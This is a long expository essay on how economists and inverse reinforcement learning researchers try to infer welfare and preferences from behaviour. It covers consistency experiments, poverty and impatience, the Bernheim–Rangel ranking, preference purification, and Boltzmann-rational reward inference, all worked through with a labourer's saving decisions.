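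The list shrinks to one value in some kinds of decision, such as when to stop doing something for good or when to replace a worn-out machine, because stopping or replacing wipes out the effects of earlier choices. Economists can also add restrictions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead draws on economic theory for assumptions about the shape of the benefits. If people give extra weight to the present on top of ordinary discounting, economists have two unknown numbers to estimate, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that they need at least two exclusion restrictions.

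All of this assumes that people have correct expectations. A Medicare patient who has never heard of the change at $2,510 will buy as usual until she reaches it, and an economist using the model will conclude that she is impatient. In Jevons's terms, the economist obtains q by assuming that she already knows p.

Even a precise estimate of the discount factor d would not settle whether discounting is a mistake, because it has no bearing on Jevons's premise that the date of a pleasure should not matter. Machine-learning researchers have since proved a more general theorem about how hard it is to tell goals from errors.

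### Consistency and wealth in a Dutch panel

Other economists look for errors they can detect without deciding how patient people ought to be. They test whether a person's choices are consistent, usually by applying the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, while the generalised axiom also covers chains of purchases. If someone buys A when he could afford B, and buys B when he could afford C, he must not buy C at prices where A would have been cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases passes this test exactly when some stable ranking in which more is always better could have produced it.

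Almost everyone makes inconsistent choices occasionally, so economists also measure how serious the inconsistency is. To calculate Afriat's efficiency index, they shrink all of a person's budgets by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. The index is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which this happens. The labourer bought basket A in March for 28 pence when B cost 24, and then bought B in June for 40 pence when A cost 36. If both budgets shrink by slightly more than a tenth, he has less than 36 pence in June and can't afford A, so buying B no longer contradicts his March choice. His index is therefore 0.9, and someone who never contradicts himself has an index of 1.

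Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts, and the rate for trading points between the accounts changed from decision to decision. A computer then picked one decision and, with equal chances, one of its two accounts. The participant received a quarter of a euro for every point in that account.

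The average index was 0.881. On average, budgets had to shrink by 3.3 percentage points more to remove contradictions from the choices of people with low incomes than from those of people with high incomes. They had to shrink by 2.6 points more for people with less education than for people with more, 2.4 points more for women than for men, and 5.1 points more for old people than for young people.

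Choi and colleagues also found that people who chose more consistently were wealthier. They compared households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structure, using the score of the member who handled the finances. In their main analysis of 517 households, a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18 percent more wealth. They got similar results when they controlled for past income and other possible explanations, and they concluded that the experiment measures a general ability to make decisions.

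That is the best evidence here for a difference in ability between groups, but it has weaknesses. The main analysis leaves out 74 households whose debts exceeded their assets, the households an observer might most suspect of bad decisions. When Choi and colleagues ran an analysis that could include them, the relationship was less certain (p = 0.054). Wealth was also not randomly assigned, so wealthier people may be more consistent because they have had more practice with investments.

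The test also misses some obvious mistakes. Someone who puts every point in the first account every time is consistent and scores 1. But if one decision offers him 50 points in the first account or 100 in the second, he is choosing an even chance of 50 points over an even chance of 100, because the accounts are equally likely to pay. It is hard to think of any attitude to risk that would justify this. Choi and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for good decisions.

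To catch such mistakes, the experimenters added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped. Someone who cares only about money should have no reason to prefer either account, so the combined set should also be consistent. The average consistency index fell from 0.881 to 0.733, which means that many participants had been choosing worse than the first test showed. However, the second test works only because the experimenters knew the odds and could assume that everyone wanted more points. Someone observing a labourer's spending does not know the odds he faces or exactly what he wants.

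A participant may be inconsistent because he misjudges a sum or clicks on the wrong spot, or because his wants have changed, like those of the labourer with a new baby. But Choi and colleagues note that people can become consistent by following a simple rule to save themselves the effort of working out what they want.

An observer can infer little about any one person from an average gap. The wealth figures imply that scores in that sample had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the gap of 0.033 between people with low and high incomes is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true because they can't exceed 1, a random person with a low income would be more consistent than a random person with a high income more than 40% of the time. Income is therefore barely better than a coin toss for guessing which of the two is more consistent,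 and a low income does not show that a particular purchase was a mistake.

### The same people in the supermarket

If consistency reflects a general ability, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent when they shop. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had monthly records of how much meat and vegetables each customer bought in 2019 and 2020, and invited the same people to make 22 decisions much like those in the Dutch experiment.

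Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the two sets of scores with any of the four indices they used. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, they found moderate correlations between decisions about risk, about sharing money and about food. Within the supermarket, correlations between types of product and between periods were generally low.

Part of the reason may be that shopping records are a poor test. A customer may buy more meat because relatives are visiting, and Chen and colleagues found that supermarket choices were more random and varied with the season, the time of day and promotions. This noise would hide a real correlation. But they also found that consistency in the experiment depended partly on experience gained during it, simple rules and cognitive ability, so the two settings may call for different skills. They suggest that consistency has several dimensions,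 as many psychologists now think intelligence does.

This makes it harder to treat the Dutch scores as a ranking of how well people run their lives, although it does not account for the link with wealth. To find out whether labourers shop badly, an observer has to study their shopping, and even that shows only whether their purchases are consistent with one another. None of these scores measures whether anyone saves too little.

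### Impatience and lack of cash

People with little money often behave as if they were impatient. This could be because impatient people become poor, because poverty makes people impatient, or because people who are short of cash have good reason to want money now. *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (Carvalho, Meier and Wang, 2016) separated some of these possibilities by comparing different groups of poor people at different times of the month.

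Across two studies, researchers randomly assigned 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less to take an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. The timing affected how much money people had. In the week before the survey, median spending in the before-payday group was 20 percent lower than in the after-payday group in the first study and 33 percent lower in the second.

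Participants in the first study divided $500 between a sooner payment and a later one that earned interest. The sooner payment would go out sometimes in four weeks and sometimes the same day. Moving it to the same day raised the amount people took early by $10.60 more in the before-payday group than in the after-payday group. People waiting for their pay therefore seemed more present-biased, meaning they gave extra weight to immediate rewards.

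The same participants also chose between completing a shorter survey soon and a longer one a month later, a choice that cash can't help with. If being short of money had weakened self-control, the before-payday group should have put off the work more, but the two groups made similar choices. Both were present-biased about work, with a monthly discount rate about nine percentage points higher when the shorter survey was due within five days than when it was due within ninety. That fits Jevons's view that this weakness is universal better than his view that some classes have much more of it, though a study of poor people alone can't show how richer people would have behaved.

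Carvalho and colleagues conclude that the before-payday group wanted the money sooner because they had no other way to get cash. They found the difference among people without a credit card, but among people with one it was half as large and not statistically significant. This is what we would expect if they are right, but the gap between cardholders and others was not itself statistically significant, so the evidence is weak.

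Some participants in the second study also did the 25-budget task from the Dutch experiment, and Carvalho and colleagues found no significant difference in consistency before and after payday. They also found no significant difference in tests of memory and attention. This counts against the idea that a temporary shortage of money makes people choose worse, but being short of money for a few days before payday is very different from a lifetime of poverty, and participants knew exactly when their money would arrive.

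Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues argue instead, in *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, that money worries use up more of poor people's attention as payday approaches. If they are right, poor people do make more mistakes at such times, but the cause would be a lack of money, and an observer who blamed their character would still be wrong.

Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, question whether experiments with money measure patience at all. They imagine a man who earns 3 units in each of two periods, can save or borrow without interest, and gets a benefit of ln c from spending c. He spends 3 in each period if his discount factor is 1, but 4 and then 2 if it is 1/2. Suppose a researcher offers him either a small sum in the first period or a slightly larger one in the second. With the lower discount factor, he cares half as much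 about the second period, but he has so little left to spend then that an extra unit would bring twice the benefit it would in the first. The two effects cancel, so he gives the researcher the same answers with either discount factor.

Choices in such an experiment therefore depend on how easily someone can move money between periods. Dean and Sautmann tested this with 1,013 households in Mali over three consecutive weeks. Participants chose between receiving 300 West African francs (about 60 American cents) in a week and receiving an amount from 50 to 400 francs immediately. They were also given the same choices with both dates a week later, and they reported their finances.

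Their apparent impatience changed with their circumstances. Participants were less keen to have money early when their income had risen or they had more savings, and keener when misfortune had made cash more urgent. They also looked more impatient in weeks when they spent more, which Dean and Sautmann attribute to the cost of misfortunes, food and other necessities. This pattern would be hard to explain if participants had ignored their outside finances when making these choices, as researchers often assume. After droughts, too, people may look impatient simply because they need to eat (*Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates*).

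The study in Mali shows how a researcher who visits a poor village once, after a bad week, could mistake the week's effects for a trait of the villagers. Jevons could have made the same mistake about artisans who were often out of work. The study does not rule out stable differences in patience between people, which could exist alongside changes from week to week.

### Tastes that people can't afford to discover

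Low income can also leave people with choices that are stable and sensible but not the best for them. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, start from the idea that people find out what they like by trying things. Trying something new means giving up something familiar, and people benefit only if they like the new thing and can buy it again.

Delaney and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 646 American participants bought imaginary fruits and bread over 10 or 20 rounds. Each unit of bread was worth 65 points, and each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points. Participants saw only a rough guess of a fruit's value until they had bought one unit of it, and then they saw the true value. The researchers randomly gave participants either 3 or 6 units to spend in each round.

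Suppose a participant guesses that a fruit is worth 55 points when it is really worth 75. If she believes her guess, she expects to lose 10 points by trying one unit in place of bread, whatever her income. Once she knows the true value, she can gain 10 points on every unit she buys, or up to 30 points a round with an income of 3 and up to 60 with an income of 6. A poorer participant therefore has less reason to try the fruit, and Delaney and colleagues found that people with lower incomes left more fruits untried.

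As the rounds went on, participants switched back and forth less and tried fewer new fruits. They continued to lose points because they never discovered some of the fruits they would have liked. They also became too pessimistic about fruits in general, because they bought the fruits they overrated and learned from the experience, but avoided the ones they underrated and never found out they were wrong. This systematic error came from the way they learned and did not require a defect in any participant.

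An observer who saw only the later rounds could easily mistake the participants' settled habits for their tastes. If she knew the fruits' true values, she might make the opposite mistake and call the poorer participants foolish for ignoring a fruit worth 75 points. Given what they knew and could spend, ignoring it could have been a good decision. The labourer who has never had ten pounds in the bank may be in the same position, because he would have to give up many dinners to learn how much he values the security.

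Delaney and colleagues built the need to learn into their experiment, so it shows what would follow if people had to discover their tastes, but not how often labourers or anyone else actually have to. One way to find out would be to give people a small savings account. If they keep adding to it when the gift ends, while similar people without one still save nothing, then their earlier lack of savings was poor evidence of what they preferred. If they spend the money and are content, the observer has some reason to think they knew their own tastes all along.

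## How welfare economics tries to separate mistakes from preferences

Economists can rarely give people a savings account and watch what they do with it, so they usually work with choices people have already made. When some of those choices contradict each other, economists must decide which to trust. Behavioural economists, who study how real decisions depart from textbook rationality, have proposed several ways to do this. Most involve excluding some choices, so it matters who decides which to exclude and whose choices they are.

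### Ranking only what never reverses

In 2009 the economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a method that does not require a theory of how people make decisions. The economist records each choice and the conditions under which the person made it. A condition, such as the order of dishes on a menu, is called a frame if it can affect what the person picks but has no bearing on how good the result is for them. The economist then ranks option x above y only if the person never picks y when x is available.

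Suppose a labourer has a shilling to spare on payday. He can buy a good dinner or a raffle ticket, or he can deposit the shilling in a savings club for thirty years at 5 percent a year. In some weeks the club's notice gives the interest rate, and in others it gives the final sum, which is about 4s. 4d. The deposit is the same either way, but his choices differ:

| On offer | Notice gives the interest rate | Notice gives the final sum |
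|---|---|---|
| Dinner or deposit | Dinner | Deposit |
| Dinner or ticket | Dinner | Dinner |
| Deposit or ticket | Deposit | Deposit |
| All three | Dinner | Deposit |

He never buys the raffle ticket when he could have the dinner or the deposit, so both rank above it. But he sometimes picks the dinner over the deposit and sometimes the reverse, so the economist can't rank those two. She can say that he would gain by swapping a raffle ticket for either of them, but not whether he would gain by eating fewer dinners and saving more.

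Suppose she asks him to work out what the deposit will be worth. He adds 5 percent of a shilling thirty times and gets 2s. 6d., because he leaves out the interest on the interest. This is evidence that he misunderstood the deposit whenever the notice gave only the rate. If she discards the choices in the middle column, the remaining ones give a complete ranking, with the deposit first, the dinner second and the ticket last.

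If she had discarded the right-hand column instead, perhaps because she thought a large sum in print impresses people too much, the dinner would have come first. The ranking therefore depends on her reasons for discarding a column. Bernheim calls a choice a mistake only if the person misunderstood what his options would bring, given the information he had, and chooses differently when he understands them. Failing a test of compound interest is not enough to show a mistake, since someone can make the right choice for the wrong reason.

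Bernheim also proves that an economist who accepts a few modest requirements has to use this ranking. One is that she must rank x above y whenever the person never picks y with x available, which commits her to every ranking the method produces. Another is that she must not criticise any choice she has kept, because she has already removed the ones she could show to be mistakes. This rules out any other rankings, because if the person sometimes picks y over x, ranking x above y would mean calling that choice a mistake.

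The method can also produce a range of values. If one student had given both median answers in the mug experiment, the mug would be worth somewhere between $3.12 and $7.12 to her. Giving her one would be worthwhile if it cost $2 and wasteful if it cost $8, but the economist couldn't say which if it cost $5.

The range can be narrow even when frames greatly change behaviour. Bernheim and two colleagues studied American workplace pensions in which employees contribute at a default rate unless they choose another. Employees act as if opting out were extremely costly, although most explanations of this behaviour imply that the cost would look small under other conditions. But only people who opt out bear the cost, and they tend to act as if it is low. The researchers therefore reached similar conclusions about welfare whether they counted the cost in full or mostly ignored it.

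### What the method leaves to the economist

This method cannot detect an error that appears under every condition. Suppose an economist claims that a man who never orders salad prefers it but always acts out of habit. Bernheim rejects the claim unless the man picks salad in some setting. By the same standard, a labourer who spends every shilling however the club describes its deposits is judged better off spending it. That may be true, or he may have a bias that no change of description removes.

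Bernheim also refuses to treat impatience as a mistake in itself. Many economists model people as present-biased, then measure welfare as if the extra weight on the present were an error. He replies that one could just as well hold that happiness comes from living in the moment and that people think too much about the future. He wonders whether the usual approach reflects "successful workaholics believing that everyone else ought to be more like them". He makes an exception for drug addiction, because there is evidence that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's system for learning which cues predict a reward. To meet his standard, Jevons would have had to show that labourers misunderstood what their savings would bring them, not just that they cared less about next year than about tonight.

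An economist must partly decide for herself how much evidence she needs before she discards a choice as a mistake. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the shop adds it at the till. They assumed that shoppers were mistaken when the tags left the tax out. Bernheim objects that the shoppers they surveyed knew about the tax. Perhaps a tag that includes it makes people dwell on handing money to the government, in which case neither choice need be a mistake. He would want evidence that shoppers forget the tax when they decide what to buy.

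Bernheim, Ambuehl and Lusardi tried to meet this standard in a study of financial education. They asked people how much they would pay for each of two equivalent investments. One might be $10 growing at 6 percent a day, compounded for 15 days, and the other $24 paid in 15 days, which is almost exactly the same amount. Someone who understands both should pay the same for each, so the gap between the two prices measures how much that person can lose by misunderstanding. Participants who took the main course understood compound interest better, and they changed what they would pay in the direction that usually corrects the error. But they were no better off overall, because they had responded to the course's motivational parts rather than its substance. An observer who assumed that people ought to value such investments more would have called the course a success.

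### Starting from a theory of the mistake

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) want to learn from mistaken choices instead of discarding them. They first offer a person bets that reveal what he believes, then compare his beliefs with the true odds. If his beliefs are false, they look for a theory of the error that also explains his behaviour elsewhere, and use it to work out what he was trying to get.

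In one of their examples, a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads six times. She can bet on tails, which gives her a 45 percent chance of winning a dollar if tails comes up, or on heads, which gives her a 55 percent chance if heads comes up. Anyone who thinks the coin is fair should bet on heads. If she bets on tails, either she enjoys betting on tails for its own sake or she believes tails is more likely. The second explanation is more plausible, especially if she bets on heads after six tails. She seems to be committing the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a side that has not come up for a while is "due".

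She then chooses to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, rather than the other way round. Suppose further bets show that she puts the chance of tails at 60 percent. If u is the benefit she gets from each kind of berry, her choice implies that

0.6 × u(blueberries) + 0.4 × u(huckleberries) > 0.4 × u(blueberries) + 0.6 × u(huckleberries)

This is true only if she likes blueberries more. After six tails she makes the opposite choice, so an observer who didn't know about the fallacy might conclude that her taste in berries changes with the coin. Once he takes her false belief into account, her choices all point to the same preference.

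The same method could help interpret the choice of a labourer who avoids a savings club because he thinks it will fail. If his bets show that he puts the chance of failure at one in two, and clubs like it fail one time in twenty, his empty account is weak evidence of how much he values the future. But Köszegi and Rabin warn that bets can mislead when a person already has a stake in the event. If the labourer had money in the club, an extra shilling would be worth more to him if the club failed than if it survived, so he might bet on failure even if he judged the odds correctly. This distortion would probably be greatest for people with no other savings, so an economist who ignored it could overestimate how often poor people hold false beliefs.

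In many cases nobody knows the true odds either. Bernheim gives the example of a student who will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She remembers passing 70 percent of her past science tests, but she actually passed 90 percent. If she offers $80 after someone reminds her of her actual record, the economist has reason to discard the first offer and keep the second. Had the ticket been priced at $70, her faulty memory would have led her to turn down a ticket she values at $80 when correctly informed, a loss of $10.

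### One mistake, two theories

A person's behaviour can reveal a mistake without revealing which one. Köszegi and Rabin give the example of a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and would commit herself to this if she could, but asks for them during labour. She may have failed to imagine how bad the pain would be because she projected her earlier state of mind onto a later one. Economists call this projection bias, and it would make her later choice the better guide to her welfare. But she may instead have always wanted a natural birth and lost her resolve under immediate pain, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide.

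Suppose a labourer resolves every Monday to save but has nothing left by Saturday night. On Monday he may be rested and unable to imagine how much he will want a night out after a week at the mill. Or he may foresee this accurately and still give in on Saturday. An economist who favours the first explanation should leave him alone, while one who favours the second has a reason to help him save.

Köszegi and Rabin think economists can test such theories against each other by looking for other behaviour that the theories predict differently. Bernheim is less hopeful. In one of his examples, two economists agree on exactly how a man chooses but disagree about his welfare. One says he picks the most noticeable option among those that are good enough, and the other says he picks the best option among those that are noticeable enough. Both use the same formula with the labels switched, so his choices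 can't show which economist is right.

Some economists would respond by ruling out theories of mistakes altogether, but Köszegi and Rabin point out that ordinary revealed preference also needs assumptions that choices can't test. Suppose someone always chooses cake over a painful death. She could still, logically, be happiest if someone imposed the death on her without giving her a choice. Nobody believes this, but no choice of hers could refute it, because once she has a choice, the death is no longer imposed. They conclude that economists should pick the most reasonable assumptions, and that perfect rationality is often not among them.

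### Preference purification

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set a more ambitious standard. According to Infante and colleagues, they judge people's welfare by what those people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Reconstructing those choices is now called preference purification. Thaler and Sunstein use the idea to defend libertarian paternalism, which means steering people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They call such steering a nudge. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, so Thaler and Sunstein think she should pick the food that makes customers better off by their own judgment.

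To purify a set of choices, an economist needs a model of how people's reasoning goes wrong. Infante and colleagues describe a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has answered survey questions about risky treatments, but his answers are inconsistent. The doctor fits a psychological model to them, with one set of numbers for how he distorts probabilities and another for how much more losses weigh on him than gains. She then replaces these numbers with those of a perfectly consistent person and uses the corrected model to choose for him. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's method, this gives her a definite answer. But she has assumed that the patient's aversion to losses is an error, when it might be something he cares about.

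Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes there is a fully rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what it wants. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect knowledge, intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If his reasons do not settle the matter, he could take whatever is in front without making any error in reasoning. His choice would then depend on the display, just as Joe's does, so the director could not use it to decide where to put the cake.

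If a rational person must have a complete ranking of cake and fruit, SuperReasoner might have to invent one arbitrarily, and it is hard to see why Joe's welfare should depend on that ranking. Infante and colleagues also find a tension in Thaler and Sunstein's argument. Thaler and Sunstein say the director can't avoid paternalism because her customers have no real preferences apart from the arrangement of the food. But they then ask her to respect her customers' own judgements, which she can do only if those judgements do not depend on the arrangement.

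I find this objection convincing where the person faces a trade-off that more thought might not resolve. It is much weaker where better information settles the question. The labourer who miscalculated his interest changed his choice when he saw the final sum on the notice, so correcting his mistake did not require an inner rational agent.

### The defenders' replies

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli, in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, rejects the standard of perfect knowledge and reasoning as untenable. He defends a weaker standard, under which people are well off when they satisfy the preferences they can form from accurate information and careful judgement. These preferences may still be partly inconsistent and incompletely informed. An economist who uses this standard doesn't need SuperReasoner, but she has to decide how much information is enough.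 Fumagalli allows the answer to vary with the choice and the people involved. This is sensible, since choosing a pension takes more knowledge than choosing a sandwich. But it would also allow an economist to demand more knowledge from a labourer than from a clerk before taking their preferences seriously.

Bernheim offers a way to judge nudges without reconstructing anyone's ideal preferences. He imagines a man who knows little about finance and saves nothing. Government advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would lead him to save 10 percent of his income, but would teach him nothing about saving. Bernheim suggests finding out what the man would choose after an adviser had explained the consequences without recommending anything. Suppose he would then save 8 percent, but would choose saving 10 percent over saving nothing. An economist can conclude that the advertisements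 make him better off without relying on her own view of how much people should save.

This test can also count against a nudge. After the same conversation, a man with debts might decide to save 2 percent, but choose saving nothing over saving 10 percent. The advertisements would then harm him. An economist who runs the test only on people with secure jobs could easily recommend a campaign that is bad for everyone else.

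Thaler and Sunstein can reply that a nudge leaves people free to refuse. That freedom protects someone who notices that a default is wrong for him and changes it. It does less for someone who keeps the default because he is busy or confused, and defaults have much of their effect because so many people keep them.

### The knowledge a planner needs

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that planners don't know enough to correct people's choices reliably. A planner who knows that people tend to save too little also needs to know how large the shortfall is, how it varies between people and what they already do about it. A labourer who knows that he spends too freely may hand his wages to his wife on payday. If the government makes him save as well, he may end up with too little to live on, or he may stop handing over his wages because he thinks the problem is solved.

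Errors can also offset each other. Suppose it would be best for a man to save two shillings a week. His short-sightedness lowers his saving by one shilling, but an exaggerated fear of the workhouse raises it by one, so he saves the right amount. A campaign that corrects only his fear will reduce his saving to one shilling and make him worse off, even though the fear was a real mistake.

Köszegi and Rabin recognise part of this problem. Some economists favour policies that help people who make one particular mistake and hardly affect those who make none. Köszegi and Rabin note that such policies may still do more harm than good to people who make other mistakes.

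Rizzo and Whitman's objection is strongest against precise interventions, such as a compulsory savings rate, and weaker against a club that prints the final sum on its notices. But it does not show that the existing arrangement is better. Even if the director does not know what her customers would choose on reflection, she still has to put something at the front of the counter. She could change the display from day to day, or ask her customers.

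### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Robert Sugden, who co-wrote the objection about the inner rational agent, proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people rather than trying to reconstruct people's preferences. Under his opportunity criterion, having more options is good for a person whether or not their preferences are consistent. An economist who uses it needs to know what people can get and on what terms, but not what they would choose if they reasoned better.

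Opening a savings bank that accepts small deposits therefore counts as an improvement for the labourer even if he never uses it. A law that forces him to save counts as a loss even if he later says he is glad of it. Because the economist doesn't discard anyone's choices, she can't discard those of the poor more often than those of the rich.

But the criterion often gives no answer. If a reform gives the labourer access to a savings bank but closes the music hall, neither his old set of options nor his new one contains the other, and the economist can't say which is better without asking how much he values each. The criterion also can't show that someone is worse off because he misunderstood his options. Two savings clubs that offer the same terms give him the same opportunities, even if one explains its terms so confusingly that he never saves with it.

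Some people want fewer options, such as a drinker who asks the publican not to serve him. Sugden's argument appeals to a person who accepts all of his choices as his own, whatever he wanted at the time. The drinker doesn't see himself that way, at least when he makes the request. Someone who accepts the objection to purification could also keep Bernheim and Rangel's incomplete rankings instead of adopting Sugden's alternative, since those rankings don't require an inner rational agent either.

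### Definite answers and neutral ones

Kolmar's argument that behaviour alone can't reveal welfare also applies to methods that allow for mistakes. In his 2026 working paper for the research network CESifo, he holds that a method can give definite rankings or stay neutral about what people ought to care about, but not both. Economists who purify preferences get definite rankings, but they must assume that loss aversion or impatience is an error. Bernheim and Rangel's method relies on fewer such assumptions and leaves more questions unanswered.

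Even their method requires the economist to decide when two options are the same. Bernheim considers a man who orders a sandwich for next week's lunch if he is hungry when he orders, and a salad if he is not. His choices are inconsistent if he cares only about what he eats, but not if he also cares about what he orders and when, because then his options differ between the two cases. Bernheim admits that economists can't avoid taking a position on what people care about. He suggests asking people, and otherwise assuming that the experience of choosing does not matter to them, because a planner could not learn much from their choices if it did. This makes the assumption useful, but it is not evidence that the man doesn't care about the experience of choosing.

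This supports Kolmar's claim that an economist needs more than behaviour, but the man could supply part of what is missing by telling her whether he minds when he orders.

### When the rule falls mainly on one group

Unlike Jevons, Thaler and Sunstein do not rank classes or races by how badly they choose. They ask readers to recognise imperfect reasoning in the people they know, so the cafeteria director has to doubt her own choices as well as her customers'. They also claim to correct people's choices by the judgement of the people themselves, whereas Jevons judged poor people's reading by his own standards.

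A rule that applies to everyone can still remove one group's choices more often than another's. Suppose an economist gives a test of compound interest to 100 clerks and 100 labourers. Eighty clerks pass but only forty labourers do, perhaps because clerks deal with interest at work. All the clerks prefer one pension scheme and all the labourers prefer another. If she ignores the choices of everyone who failed, two-thirds of the remaining people will prefer the clerks' scheme, although the whole group is evenly divided.

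Under Bernheim and Rangel's method, she should instead discard the choices people made under the confusing description, then look at what the same people choose when they understand the schemes. If she skips the second step to save money, she may have no choices left from the labourers who failed. The definition would then produce a contradiction, because each scheme would rank above the other for a man who has never chosen between them. She would have to fill the gap with her own view or with the preferences of people who passed, most of whom are clerks.

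An economist who uses Köszegi and Rabin's method could treat the groups unequally in another way. If a clerk resolves on Monday to save his money but spends it on Saturday, she might conclude that he had underestimated how much he would need a night out. If a labourer does the same, she might conclude that he lacks self-control. She would then trust the clerk's Saturday choice and overrule the labourer's, although they behaved identically. Mill accused Carlyle of the same kind of double standard. To justify treating them differently, the economist would need separate evidence about what each man understood on Monday, which their occupations do not provide.

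## The rationality assumption in inverse reinforcement learning

An economist who wants to overrule a labourer's Saturday choice needs separate evidence about what the labourer understood on Monday. Developers of AI systems that learn from records of behaviour rarely have such evidence. They usually assume instead that people choose well for their own ends, apart from some random errors. The first work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) made the stricter assumption that people never make such errors.

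### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward functions would make an observed policy the best available. The designer describes the person's world as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. She also picks a discount factor, γ, and then looks for R, a list of each state's reward.

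Let action 1 be whatever the person usually does in each state. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition that R has to meet:

(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every state i and every other action a

Here P₁(i) lists the chances of reaching each state next if the person acts as usual in state i, and Pₐ(i) lists the chances if he takes action a. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward he can expect from each state onwards if he keeps acting as usual. The inequality therefore requires that he can never expect a higher total by doing something else once and then going back to his usual behaviour. Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward of the state he is in drops out, because he gets it whatever he does next.

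Take a labourer who buys a good dinner every payday, and let a week with that dinner be worth d to him. If he saves the money once, he has a plain week worth nothing and then a week worth c, perhaps because he can pay for a doctor. After that he is back where he started. The condition compares the two fortnights:

d + γd ≥ γc

If γ is 0.9 and d is positive, this holds whenever c is at most 2.11 times d. So he may value the week with the doctor twice as much as a week with a good dinner, place no value on it, or dislike it. If the designer sets γ at 0.5 instead, the limit rises to three times d.

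Setting both d and c to zero also works, since zero is at least as great as zero. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition for any behaviour, because every future then has a value of zero and no other action can lead to a better one. The labourer would also meet the condition if he saved on every payday. Komanduru and Honorio call this solution degenerate because it makes every policy optimal, as would a reward of seven in every state.

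Ng and Russell knew that many reward functions would fit, and suggested choosing the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. In one version, the designer maximises the gaps between the usual action and the next best one, minus a penalty for large rewards. Komanduru and Honorio point out that this was a way to get a unique answer. The rule was not derived from evidence about people. In the dinner example, the gap is widest when c is as low as the designer allows, so with a small penalty the labourer would appear to hate the week in which he can pay a doctor, although nothing he did suggests that.

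### Allowing for slips

If the labourer spends on some paydays and saves on others in identical circumstances, he can be choosing optimally every time only if the two options are exactly equally good. That is hard to believe, so most designers now allow for mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, the probability that someone picks option a is

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

where Q(a) is the value of option a, including what it leads to, and the sum runs over all the options b. The number β is the rationality parameter. If β is zero, he picks at random. As β grows, he picks the best option more and more reliably. Costly mistakes are also rarer than cheap ones: with β at 1 and two options, he picks the better one 73 percent of the time if it is worth 1 more, and 95 percent of the time if it is worth 3 more.

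Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived a similar formula in a different way in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to assign a probability to every route a driver could take. They required the model to match the drivers' average behaviour, such as how many miles they drove on each type of road, and otherwise to favour no route over another. In the resulting distribution, a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The formula has no separate β because scaling up all the rewards has the same effect as raising β.

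The formula can give different results depending on whether the designer applies it to whole routes or to one turn at a time. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. The formula gives each route a probability of one third when applied to whole routes, but when applied at each junction it gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. If drivers actually use all three equally often, a designer who works junction by junction will see two thirds of them take the shared stretch and wrongly infer that it leads to something better.

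By the time Armstrong and Mindermann published *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the maximum entropy approach had mostly replaced the maximum-margin method. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, called the Boltzmann model the most popular model of random choice for inferring rewards. Researchers have also modeled particular biases, but these models have not clearly displaced the Boltzmann model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using* (2025) still describes maximum entropy IRL as especially appealing and uses it as the baseline for evaluating a new method.

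### Eighty choices in a hundred

Suppose the labourer spends his spare money on 80 of 100 paydays and saves it on the other 20. With two options, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

probability of spending / probability of saving = exp(β × (r_spend − r_save))

The ratio is 80 to 20, or 4, so β times the difference in reward is ln 4, about 1.39. His choices determine only this product, so the difference depends on the value assumed for β. If β is 1, spending is worth about 1.39 more to him than saving. If β is 2, the difference is about 0.69, and if β is one half, it is about 2.77.

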